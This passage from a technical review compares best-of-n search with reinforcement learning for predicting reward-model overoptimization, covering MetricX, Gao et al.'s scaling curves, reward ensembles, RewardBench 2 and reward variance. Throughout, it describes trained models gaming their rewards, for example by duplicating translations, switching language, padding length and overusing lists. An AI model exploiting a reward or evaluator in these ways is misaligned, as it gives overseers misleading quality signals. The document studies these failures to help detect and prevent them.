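The trick works because MetricX-24 receives its input as one string of text, and Juraska and colleagues trained it on three formats: source and translation, translation and reference, and source, translation and reference together. If the translation contains a second copy of itself, the string resembles a format with a reference, and the translation matches that apparent reference perfectly. In the printed example, the translation turns USA Gymnastics into a general sports association, and MetricX still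 gives it −2.91. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a successor that keeps this mixture of formats.

Juraska and colleagues had tested MetricX-24 on duplication by comparing a translation with the same translation written twice. The metric scored the single copy higher in more than 99% of cases, and they left their duplication examples out of the training data because it handled the problem without them. However, those tests used a real reference, which the training reward did not have, and the duplicated translations had no label between the copies. As with COMET and swapped numbers, a metric passed a test on a simple artificial error and then failed on a version that a model produced.

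The exploit did not appear when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca. Larger models may repeat a translation in this way so rarely that training has little to reinforce. LLaMAX may also have learned an easier exploit first, since it ended up writing in the wrong language almost all the time. If so, blocking wrong languages might have exposed the self-reference exploit later, though the runs with a language check show no sign of this.

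We don't know how often the small model repeated itself before training, so we can't say whether a search would have found the repetition. But a developer who searched the small model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one to save compute could have spent time on an exploit that the larger model never learned.

### Best-of-32 compared with reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues ran one search at scale, using the repaired reward. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence from the starting LLaMAX, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the model on the translations they kept. This is one round of RAFT with a larger pool of candidates. In the table, xCOMET and MetricX use reference translations and give outputs in the wrong language the minimum score.

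| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| Fine-tuned on best-of-32 winners | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| Trained with GRPO | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |

GRPO and fine-tuning on the search winners both improved every score, so the winners correctly indicated the direction of the changes from training. They indicated the size of those changes less accurately. Fine-tuning on the winners achieved 70% of GRPO's gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gain in xCOMET and in MetricX, the metric used in the reward.

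Some of GRPO's extra gain on the learned metrics could therefore be metric interference. It can't all be interference, because native speakers preferred the GRPO model to its starting model by 42% to 24% for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and by 51% to 10% for English–Kannada. The speakers did not rate the model fine-tuned on the search winners, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the two methods a reader would notice.

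Liu and colleagues did not report the same search with MetricX alone, though they already had the model, the metric and the language identifier it required. Ranking 32 samples per sentence by this unrepaired reward and running language identification on the top-ranked sample for each would have shown directly whether search predicts the rise from 7.67% to 92.43%.

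## Best-of-n and PPO run against the same reward models

In the translation studies, search and training nearly always differed in something besides the method, such as the starting model or the references. Gao and colleagues removed most of these differences by optimizing the same reward models with both best-of-n and PPO, from the same starting model. They measured how far each method could go before the answers got worse. Answer quality rises and then declines in a similar pattern under both methods, but the point where best-of-n peaks is not enough to predict where PPO will peak.

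### A reward model in place of human raters

Measuring the decline takes very many ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human raters. It scored pairs of answers to a wide range of written instructions, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the preferred one. They created 100,000 pairs, set aside 10,000 for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The starting model was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

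They shifted the scores so that the starting model's average was 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting model's average.

### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues tried various formulas for the average gold reward R and settled on these:

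best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The two methods have separately fitted coefficients. For best-of-n, α is how much gold reward each unit of d initially adds. For PPO, α is the gold reward at d = 1. In both, β determines how quickly the gains shrink as d grows.

Using the square root has a theoretical basis. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that if the gold reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method of choosing outputs can raise its average by more than σ·√(2·KL), or about 1.4·σ·d. The best possible gain is therefore linear in d, and the fitted curves describe how far the gain from an imperfect reward model falls below it. The PPO formula exceeds this limit very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it probably doesn't hold there.

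Setting each formula's derivative to zero gives the position of its peak. The condition is α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-n and α − β·log d − β = 0 for PPO. Substituting each solution into its formula gives the height of the peak.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

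One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak gold reward of 1.25 at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. At n = 60,000, the gold reward is 1.16, 7% below the peak. The gain disappears only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, also invented, PPO peaks at 106 nats with a gold reward of 1.55 and loses the whole gain at 786 nats. Even a very large search may therefore show only a slight decline for a reward model that could ruin a long training run, so a developer should take a small but consistent drop in gold reward seriously.

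### Predicting a larger search from a smaller one

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then extended the search to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because they could not have adjusted the formula to match the results. But increasing n 60-fold increases d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. They also fitted the PPO formula to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen the later data when they chose that formula.

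These predictions work only within one method. The results give no way to convert the α and β of a search into those of a PPO run. In both methods, though, β falls smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger, so a proxy that held up better against search also held up better against PPO, at least within a family of reward models that differed only in size. For PPO, a single value of α fitted every size.

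Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data meant higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

### What carries over from search to training

PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same change in gold reward, whether that change is a gain or a loss. Best-of-n's divergence grows only logarithmically with n. Each PPO step updates the model produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

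Some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward. Suppose the starting model begins one answer in a thousand with "Certainly", and PPO happens to make it begin every answer that way. This adds 6.9 nats, more than the total for a best-of-1,000 search, even if the word affects neither reward model's score. Comparing a search and a training run at equal KL therefore doesn't compare equal amounts of optimization. Khalaf and colleagues cite proofs that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence, but a real PPO run may diverge more than it needs to for the reward it gains.

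The proxy reward is a better common scale, since both methods optimize it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. At first, PPO needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

A developer can use this similarity as a rough guide. If the search winners stop improving at a certain proxy reward, a training run that reaches the same proxy reward is due for a careful check. The run may not have peaked by then, but checking too early does little harm. The search offers no guidance once PPO exceeds the highest proxy reward the search reached.

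Gao and colleagues also compared starting models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This suggests that a search on a smaller model might give a fair idea of where a larger one will peak. However, they tried only two sizes, and in translation the choice of starting model changed the result considerably.

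The second concerns the KL penalty. With a penalty, PPO reached a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but no higher gold reward. The penalty acted much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why random errors can't explain the fall

Gao and colleagues also consider the model behind the winner's curse, in which the score is quality plus random noise. They call its effect regressional Goodhart, a term from an existing classification of the ways Goodhart's law operates. Let X be the gold reward and Z an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Among outputs with proxy reward c, the average gold reward is:

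average of X = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error has a third of the variance of the gold reward, each additional point of proxy reward adds 0.75 points of gold reward. The fraction is always positive, so the gold reward rises whenever the proxy reward does. The model therefore can't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets α through regressional Goodhart, in which noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward from the start. It attributes β mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep adding points for length long after extra length stops helping.

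The noise model assumes that errors are normally distributed, or at least small and bounded. Heavy-tailed errors can make the gold reward fall, but if they are independent of quality, they can't push it below the starting model's average. For any given error, a better output gets a higher proxy reward than a worse one, so selecting for high proxy rewards can't favor worse outputs overall. A developer can therefore compare the selected outputs with random samples from the same pool. If the selected outputs are worse on average, the errors must depend on quality. Either the reward model overrates some kind of bad output, or it scores bad outputs more erratically than good ones.

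In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested the noise model on more recent language models. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each one. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They optimized against each reward model with best-of-1,280 and with PPO, on 2,733 prompts.

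If the noise model were right, a proxy's accuracy on pairs of answers would determine how much of its gain is real. About 10% of the gain would be real for a proxy that agrees with the gold model on 60% of pairs, half for one with 75% agreement, and about 90% for one with 90% agreement. Under best-of-n, some combinations of proxy and gold model did not fit the predicted relationship. The gold reward hardly fell for any proxy when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, but it fell for nearly all of them when the gold model was the one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Combinations with similar accuracy behaved quite differently, so Wen and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone may not predict overoptimization.

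### A repair that worked for search but not fully for PPO

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and then tried to reduce overoptimization. They started from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In some runs they mislabeled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters. Best-of-n search went up to n = 12,500, and PPO ran for 3,000 steps.

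To fix the problem, Coste and colleagues replaced the single reward model with an ensemble of five, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four of the reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it −3. The mean is 1 and the lowest score is −3. The variance is 4, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives −1. The second and third methods are conservative because a single low score can greatly reduce the combined score.

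Under best-of-n, the conservative ensembles eliminated overoptimization, with or without mislabeled pairs. When the labels were noisy, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to a decline in gold reward, but ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Someone who switched to a conservative ensemble and repeated the search would have concluded that the new reward was safe to train on.

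PPO without a KL penalty still overoptimized the conservative ensembles, though less than it did a single reward model. A small penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped this without noticeably lowering the gold reward, and the results remained stable even in runs of 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. Best-of-n search had therefore correctly identified the ensembles as a better reward, but it had made them look more resistant to overoptimization than they were under PPO.

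Without mislabeled pairs, Coste and colleagues had difficulty observing any overoptimization in best-of-n, even at n = 12,500. They also found that reward models differing only in their random seeds behaved differently. In one group of five, the reward model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Developers should therefore search against the exact reward model they will use in training.

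### Different bad answers from the same reward

The samples printed by Coste and colleagues also show that the two methods can fail in different ways. One prompt asks for the closest airport to Seattle. Both methods name the right airport, but the best-of-n winner under a single reward model adds an irrelevant claim about direct flights from San Francisco, and the PPO model repeats over and over that the airport is a major hub and a popular destination. Another prompt asks for an analogy to explain cloud computing. Best-of-n chooses a vague comparison with the sky, while the PPO model repeats itself at length about data, servers and the future of technology.

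Coste and colleagues report that best-of-n generally produced short, poor answers, while PPO produced very long, repetitive ones. A developer who read only the answers best-of-n selected would have looked for factual errors and vagueness, and might have missed the bias towards length. Checking whether longer answers in the same pool scored higher on average might still have revealed it. Coste and colleagues do not report that check, and the samples come from only a few prompts.

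In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues counted specific changes of this kind. They also tested ensembles under both methods, but trained their reward models on human preferences in two of the three tasks. For each task and model size, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models with nearly the same accuracy. They ran best-of-n with n up to 64 for summaries and 32 for a chat assistant, and evaluated the outputs with a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2.

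The reward models differed more under best-of-n search than their accuracy suggested. Two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, and each scored the other's top responses much lower. Ensembles from different pretraining runs gave better results than single reward models under both methods. But PPO moved the policy much further from the starting model than best-of-n did, and in some PPO runs the larger reward model's score fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles from different pretraining runs. The PaLM 2 judge's ratings showed more decline than the scores from the larger reward model, which was trained on the same data as the reward models it evaluated.

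Even the best ensembles did not prevent several exploits, because all their members shared them:

- The chat assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer claims that could be wrong.

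Eisenstein and colleagues did not report the same counts for the best-of-n winners, although a short program could have produced them. If the starting model used lists as often as the preferred answers it had learned from, about 93% of pools of 32 would have contained at least one answer with a list, so best-of-n could usually have selected one. A clear excess of lists among the winners would then have predicted the change before training began.

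### Experiments on newer models

A direct repeat of the comparison on current models is hard to find. The closest is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. It uses 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. Its main finding is that the highest gold reward a search can reach grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this formula explains 99.2% of the variation, although plain log M explains 99.0%.

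The paper compares best-of-n with exponential tilting, which applies the formula for the optimum of KL-penalized training to the sampled responses. Tilting follows the same scaling law as best-of-n. But it only reweights the same 8,192 responses, so its divergence can't exceed about 9 nats and it can't produce an answer that the search never sampled. The agreement therefore shows that two ways of selecting from one pool give similar results. The paper does not train any model on these rewards and leaves that to future work.

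Other recent papers test improved reward models with both best-of-n and PPO, but on different starting models. *APLOT* (2025) changes reward-model training by adapting the margin between preferred and rejected answers. In best-of-n searches on 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the gold score rose steadily over the whole range. In PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average result was 58.55, against 55.68 with the baseline reward model. The change helped in both settings, but the higher PPO average doesn't show whether overoptimization disappeared in training as it had in the search.

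The basic failure persists in newer models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compared three reward models, and the best-of-405 winners chosen by the standard one had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores. When *GRAM* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO against the baseline reward models, gold scores began to fall early in training while proxy scores rose.

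### When the gold model is wrong

Most of these results depend on a gold reward model, which also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Winning answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
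| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer, a sponge, wins at n = 10. At every larger n the winner is wrong, yet the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge. A person would have seen the answers go wrong and stay wrong, whereas the gold scores suggest a full recovery. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may make correlated errors, in which case the real decline would be larger than the measured one.

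Averaging over many prompts smooths out such oddities but doesn't reveal what the reward model favors. In this example, the later winners are all full sentences that sound like dictionary definitions, and the correct answer is two words long. Reading more winners could show whether the proxy penalizes short answers in general. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the same kind of prompts, optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. They did not count such answers in either the searches or the PPO runs, so their curves can't show whether the two methods exploited the same flaw.

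They also did not test whether best-of-n ranks a varied set of reward models in the same order as PPO. The two rankings may differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n but argues that the same isn't true for training. Wen and colleagues had results from both methods for all 90 combinations, but they compared each method's results with the reward models' accuracy, not with the other method's results.

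## Reward-model benchmarks: predicting search and predicting training

A benchmark scores many reward models on the same fixed set of prompts and answers. Some benchmark builders also check whether a high score leads to good results when the reward model is used for best-of-n search or for training. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, includes both checks for the same 17 reward models and the same starting model, so its results show whether best-of-n and PPO rank a varied set of reward models in the same order. The worst reward model did poorly with both methods, but the two rankings of the good ones were unrelated.

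### How RewardBench 2 scores a reward model

Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones. The reward model earns a point if it scores the good answer highest, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers |
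|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They handle a potentially harmful request wrongly |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but there are also many right answers |

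The Ties domain has its own scoring rule. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would train a language model to answer "red" every time. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

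Picking the best of four answers is a small best-of-n search in which the benchmark builders already know which answer is good. It is harder than comparing pairs. If a reward model ranks the good answer above any single bad one 80% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it picks the good answer out of four 51% of the time. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on this task than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs.

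A benchmark's difficulty also depends on where its bad answers come from. For the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues prompted language models to insert subtle errors into some answers and took others from ordinary output. The ordinary errors were harder for reward models to detect. Similarly, COMET had passed a test built from artificial errors but then failed in the search.

Mathematics is a more extreme case. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training mathematics models, reports that many reward models with more than 95% accuracy on the mathematics problems in RewardBench scored only 20% to 37% on RewardMATH. RewardMATH makes the reward model choose among more than two solutions, but that alone can't explain the drop. A reward model with an independent 95% chance of ranking the correct solution above each of nine wrong ones would still choose correctly 63% of the time. *AceMath* attributes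 much of the drop to solutions unlike those the reward models were trained on, and reports that training on varied, model-generated solutions reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. This evidence compares two benchmarks and doesn't measure the results of search or training.

### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

For the search test, Malik and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven existing tests, including grade-school mathematics, programming and factual questions. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, then averaged the test scores of the picked answers to get that reward model's result.

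The Pearson correlation between these results and the benchmark scores was 0.87. Of the six domains, Factuality was the best predictor. Mathematics scores predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

The correlation covers reward models that vary widely in quality, which makes a high figure easier to reach. It also depends on a fairly weak starting model. Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones, but these got so many of the 16 answers right that choosing among them mattered little. A developer with a strong model would have the same problem and need harder prompts.

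### Seventeen PPO runs

For the training test, Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models they had trained themselves, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They set the KL penalty weight to 0.05 and measured the average score on nine tests. The starting model averaged 54.1.

Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and were trained on preference data with prompts like those in the PPO runs. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but the models trained with them all finished with scores between 59.5 and 60.7. Above a fairly low threshold, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better trained model. Three other Tulu-based reward models were trained on preference data containing deliberately flipped labels, and the models trained with them finished at 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

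The other five reward models had high benchmark scores but did not match the training set-up. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, and led to scores of only 54.5 to 56.4. Two started from Tulu but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. They led to scores of 57.0 and 58.5.

The Llama-based reward models are mismatched only in their later training, since Llama Instruct and Tulu both descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. When Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty, the gap remained. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

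### The same reward models in both tests

The table lists all 17 reward models in order of their best-of-16 results. "Both" means the Tulu and Skywork preference data together. The two columns average over different sets of tests, so only the models' rankings can be compared between columns.

| Starting point of the reward model | Preference data | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct | Both | 56.4 | 54.5 |
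| Llama Instruct | Both | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Both | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu RL | Both | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu RL | Both | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 49.8 | 56.4 |
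| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The three reward models that did best in the search were among the worst for training. Training with the one that did best in the search raised the starting model's average by only 0.4 points. The search used the starting model's own answers, and these reward models selected well among them, so poor scoring of those answers can't be the cause. They may have wrongly scored the new kinds of answers that appeared as PPO changed the model. The training prompts also differed from the test prompts, and a reward model's scores may be too close together to train on even when their order is right.

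Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Malik and colleagues don't report it for these two columns, but it can be calculated from their figures.

| Reward models included | Number | Rank correlation between best-of-16 and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts, labels not flipped | 9 | 0.00 |
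| The same, without the one that did worst in the search | 8 | 0.05 |
| Tulu-based, matching prompts, including flipped labels | 12 | 0.54 |
| All | 17 | 0.13 |

Among reward models that match the training set-up, best-of-16 therefore helps to identify the broken ones but not to choose among the nine good ones. The benchmark score predicts PPO results for these nine no better. Its rank correlation is 0.61 with their search results but −0.33 with their PPO results.

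The ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns looks much more favorable, at 0.85 for all 17 reward models, but it drops below 0.2 without the disastrous model in the last row. Anyone who validates a search test should therefore check how much correlation remains after removing the extreme cases.

A correlation of zero among nine reward models is weak evidence too, because with so few models the true rank correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.65 and 0.65. The PPO results also span only 1.2 points, compared with 5.8 for the search. Two of the nine reward models have the same starting point, data, learning rate and number of epochs, but their PPO results are 59.5 and 60.3. If repeating a run with the same settings can shift the result by 0.8 points, the PPO order within a range of 1.2 points is probably mostly noise, which no test could predict.

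### Why average test scores say little about exploits

The PPO column shows how well the trained models did on standard tests, which can miss an exploit entirely. For example, if a reward model gives extra points for lists, the trained model may turn every answer into a list while solving as many arithmetic problems as before. A test that checks only the final number would not show the change. Eisenstein and colleagues' chat assistant partly acquired this habit of answering in lists.

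Malik and colleagues also report results for the best intermediate version of each trained model, across a variety of hyperparameter settings. If the test scores in a run rose and then fell, as in the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues, the table would show only the peak. Two reward models could both have a result of 60 even if training with one stayed stable and training with the other collapsed soon after the peak. Reporting the peak makes sense for finding the best model, but it hides much of the damage that a search for exploits is meant to predict.

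So the low rank correlations don't show that search finds the wrong exploits. Testing that would require counting specific flaws, such as lists or invented facts, in both the best-of-16 winners and the trained models' outputs. The 17 reward models would be well suited to this test because they include cases where search and training give clearly different results.

Malik and colleagues found the same problem with other benchmarks. They also scored the 17 reward models on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The benchmarks' scores correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98 across these models, and all of them tracked the best-of-16 results well and the PPO results poorly.

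### Accuracy and policy regret

Wen and colleagues measured how well accuracy on pairs of answers predicts the gold reward after optimization with best-of-n and with PPO. They again used their ten reward models with different shares of flipped labels as the proxy and gold models, and ran PPO without a KL penalty.

Their outcome measure is policy regret, the loss from optimizing the proxy reward instead of the gold reward. An exact figure would require the best possible model within a given KL divergence, which nobody can compute. They therefore estimate it with a ratio:

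normalized drop ratio = (G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

Each G is an average gold reward. G_start is for the starting model, G_proxy is for the model optimized against the proxy, and G_gold is for a model optimized against the gold reward with the same settings. If these are 0, 1.5 and 2, the ratio is 0.75, so the model optimized against the proxy gained three quarters as much as the one optimized against the gold reward. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A negative ratio means that optimizing against the proxy left the model worse than it started.

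The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-n optimizing more locally and stably, which makes its results easier to predict from the reward model's errors.

They also tested which pairs of answers are most informative by ranking several answers to each prompt by gold reward and pairing answers from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the better answer came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. It best predicted PPO results when the pairs combined a top answer with one from the middle. PPO pushes the model further towards high-reward answers, so it matters more whether the reward model can tell an excellent answer from a fairly good one. A developer who wants to predict training should therefore check whether the reward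 model ranks the best answers correctly, and not only whether it rejects the bad ones.

Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted the outcome on those prompts much better for best-of-n (a rank correlation of 0.61) than for PPO (0.15). For PPO, accuracy on safety prompts was a better predictor of the mathematics outcome, at 0.31. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompts influence each other during PPO. Search treats each prompt separately, but training changes one set of weights for all of them, so a habit that earns rewards on chat prompts can spread to mathematics. A search that finds no problems on mathematics prompts alone would not rule that out.

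The answers used to estimate a reward model's accuracy don't necessarily have to come from the model that the developer will train. For best-of-n, the original RewardBench answers, which came from various models, predicted the outcome better than the starting model's own answers. For PPO, the starting model's own answers gave the highest correlation, 0.65, but the margin over the RewardBench answers was within the noise. A developer still has to sample from the starting model to learn which exploits it already produces.

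These correlations probably overstate what accuracy can predict in practice. The ten reward models shared an architecture and training method and differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, whereas reward models from different developers vary in many more ways. In the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, mismatched starting points weakened the prediction most.

### The spread of scores

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one reward model gives four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 points and another gives them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Best-of-n selects the same answer with either one. In training, the second produces advantages a hundred times smaller, so the model changes very slowly, and a KL penalty that suited the first reward model could cancel almost all of the gain.

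*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Razin, Wang and colleagues, develops this point into a theory. The theory centers on reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's score and the mean score for that prompt, over the outputs of the model being trained. Multiplying all scores by a constant trivially changes the variance, so Razin and colleagues first put the reward models on a common scale. A reward model with low variance then hardly distinguishes among the outputs the starting model is likely to produce, although it may give other outputs widely different scores.

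They prove a lower bound on how long training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. With V for the average reward variance at the start:

training time ≥ constant × V^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both the proxy reward and the gold reward, however accurate the reward model is. The proof assumes very small update steps and exact gradients, which real training only approximates.

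The experiments measured outcomes only for training. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on demonstrations, then trained it with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each output's score with the average score of the other outputs for the same prompt. The gold reward was an existing reward model, ArmoRM. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of outputs from the starting model and from other models. A sixth, artificial proxy ranked every output exactly as the gold model did but gave scores that were closer together.

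| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in gold reward after one epoch |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the starting model's outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures don't mean that accuracy does harm, because they come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy can correlate differently with the outcome in other sets of reward models.

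In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The gold model's variance was 0.26, while the five trained proxies had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. In longer runs, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. How reward models compare therefore depends on when training stops, and the one that looks best after one epoch may be the first to cause overoptimization.

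Razin and colleagues then tried four public reward models on several starting models. The reward model that raised gold reward the most differed between starting models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting model and raised proxy reward the most, but it was inaccurate, so gold reward did not rise accordingly. This combination of high variance and low accuracy is the most worrying for developers, because training moves quickly and partly in the wrong direction.

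Every output in a search pool has a score, so the pool can be used to estimate reward variance. If the highest-scoring outputs are bad, the reward model's flaw may spread early in training when the variance is high. It may take longer to appear when the variance is low, and a short trial run could miss it. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which should weaken the link between variance and training speed, although Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

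Low variance might also explain why the Llama-based reward models did well in search and badly in PPO, but this is a guess because Malik and colleagues did not report the variances. They found that reward models tend to give higher scores to the outputs of the model they were built from, which would be another reason for a reward model to suit one starting model better than another.

### Training on search winners and asking people

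Frick and colleagues used human votes on trained models as the outcome. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One compares reward models' preferences with 16,038 human votes between pairs of answers. The other measures best-of-n performance, with up to 32 answers per prompt, on five tests with checkable answers.

The benchmark was validated by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO nine times, each time on preferences from a different reward model. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the answer at a randomly chosen rank among the same 16 became the rejected one. Because the preferred answers were best-of-16 winners, this training is unusually close to search.

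Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. The starting model received a rating of 1178, and the 95% confidence intervals extend about 10 points in each direction.

| Reward model | Best-of-n score | Agreement with human votes | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.650 | 66.6% | 1216 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.598 | 61.0% | 1173 |
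| OffsetBias-8B | 0.597 | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.579 | 64.6% | 1209 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.574 | 59.3% | 1172 |
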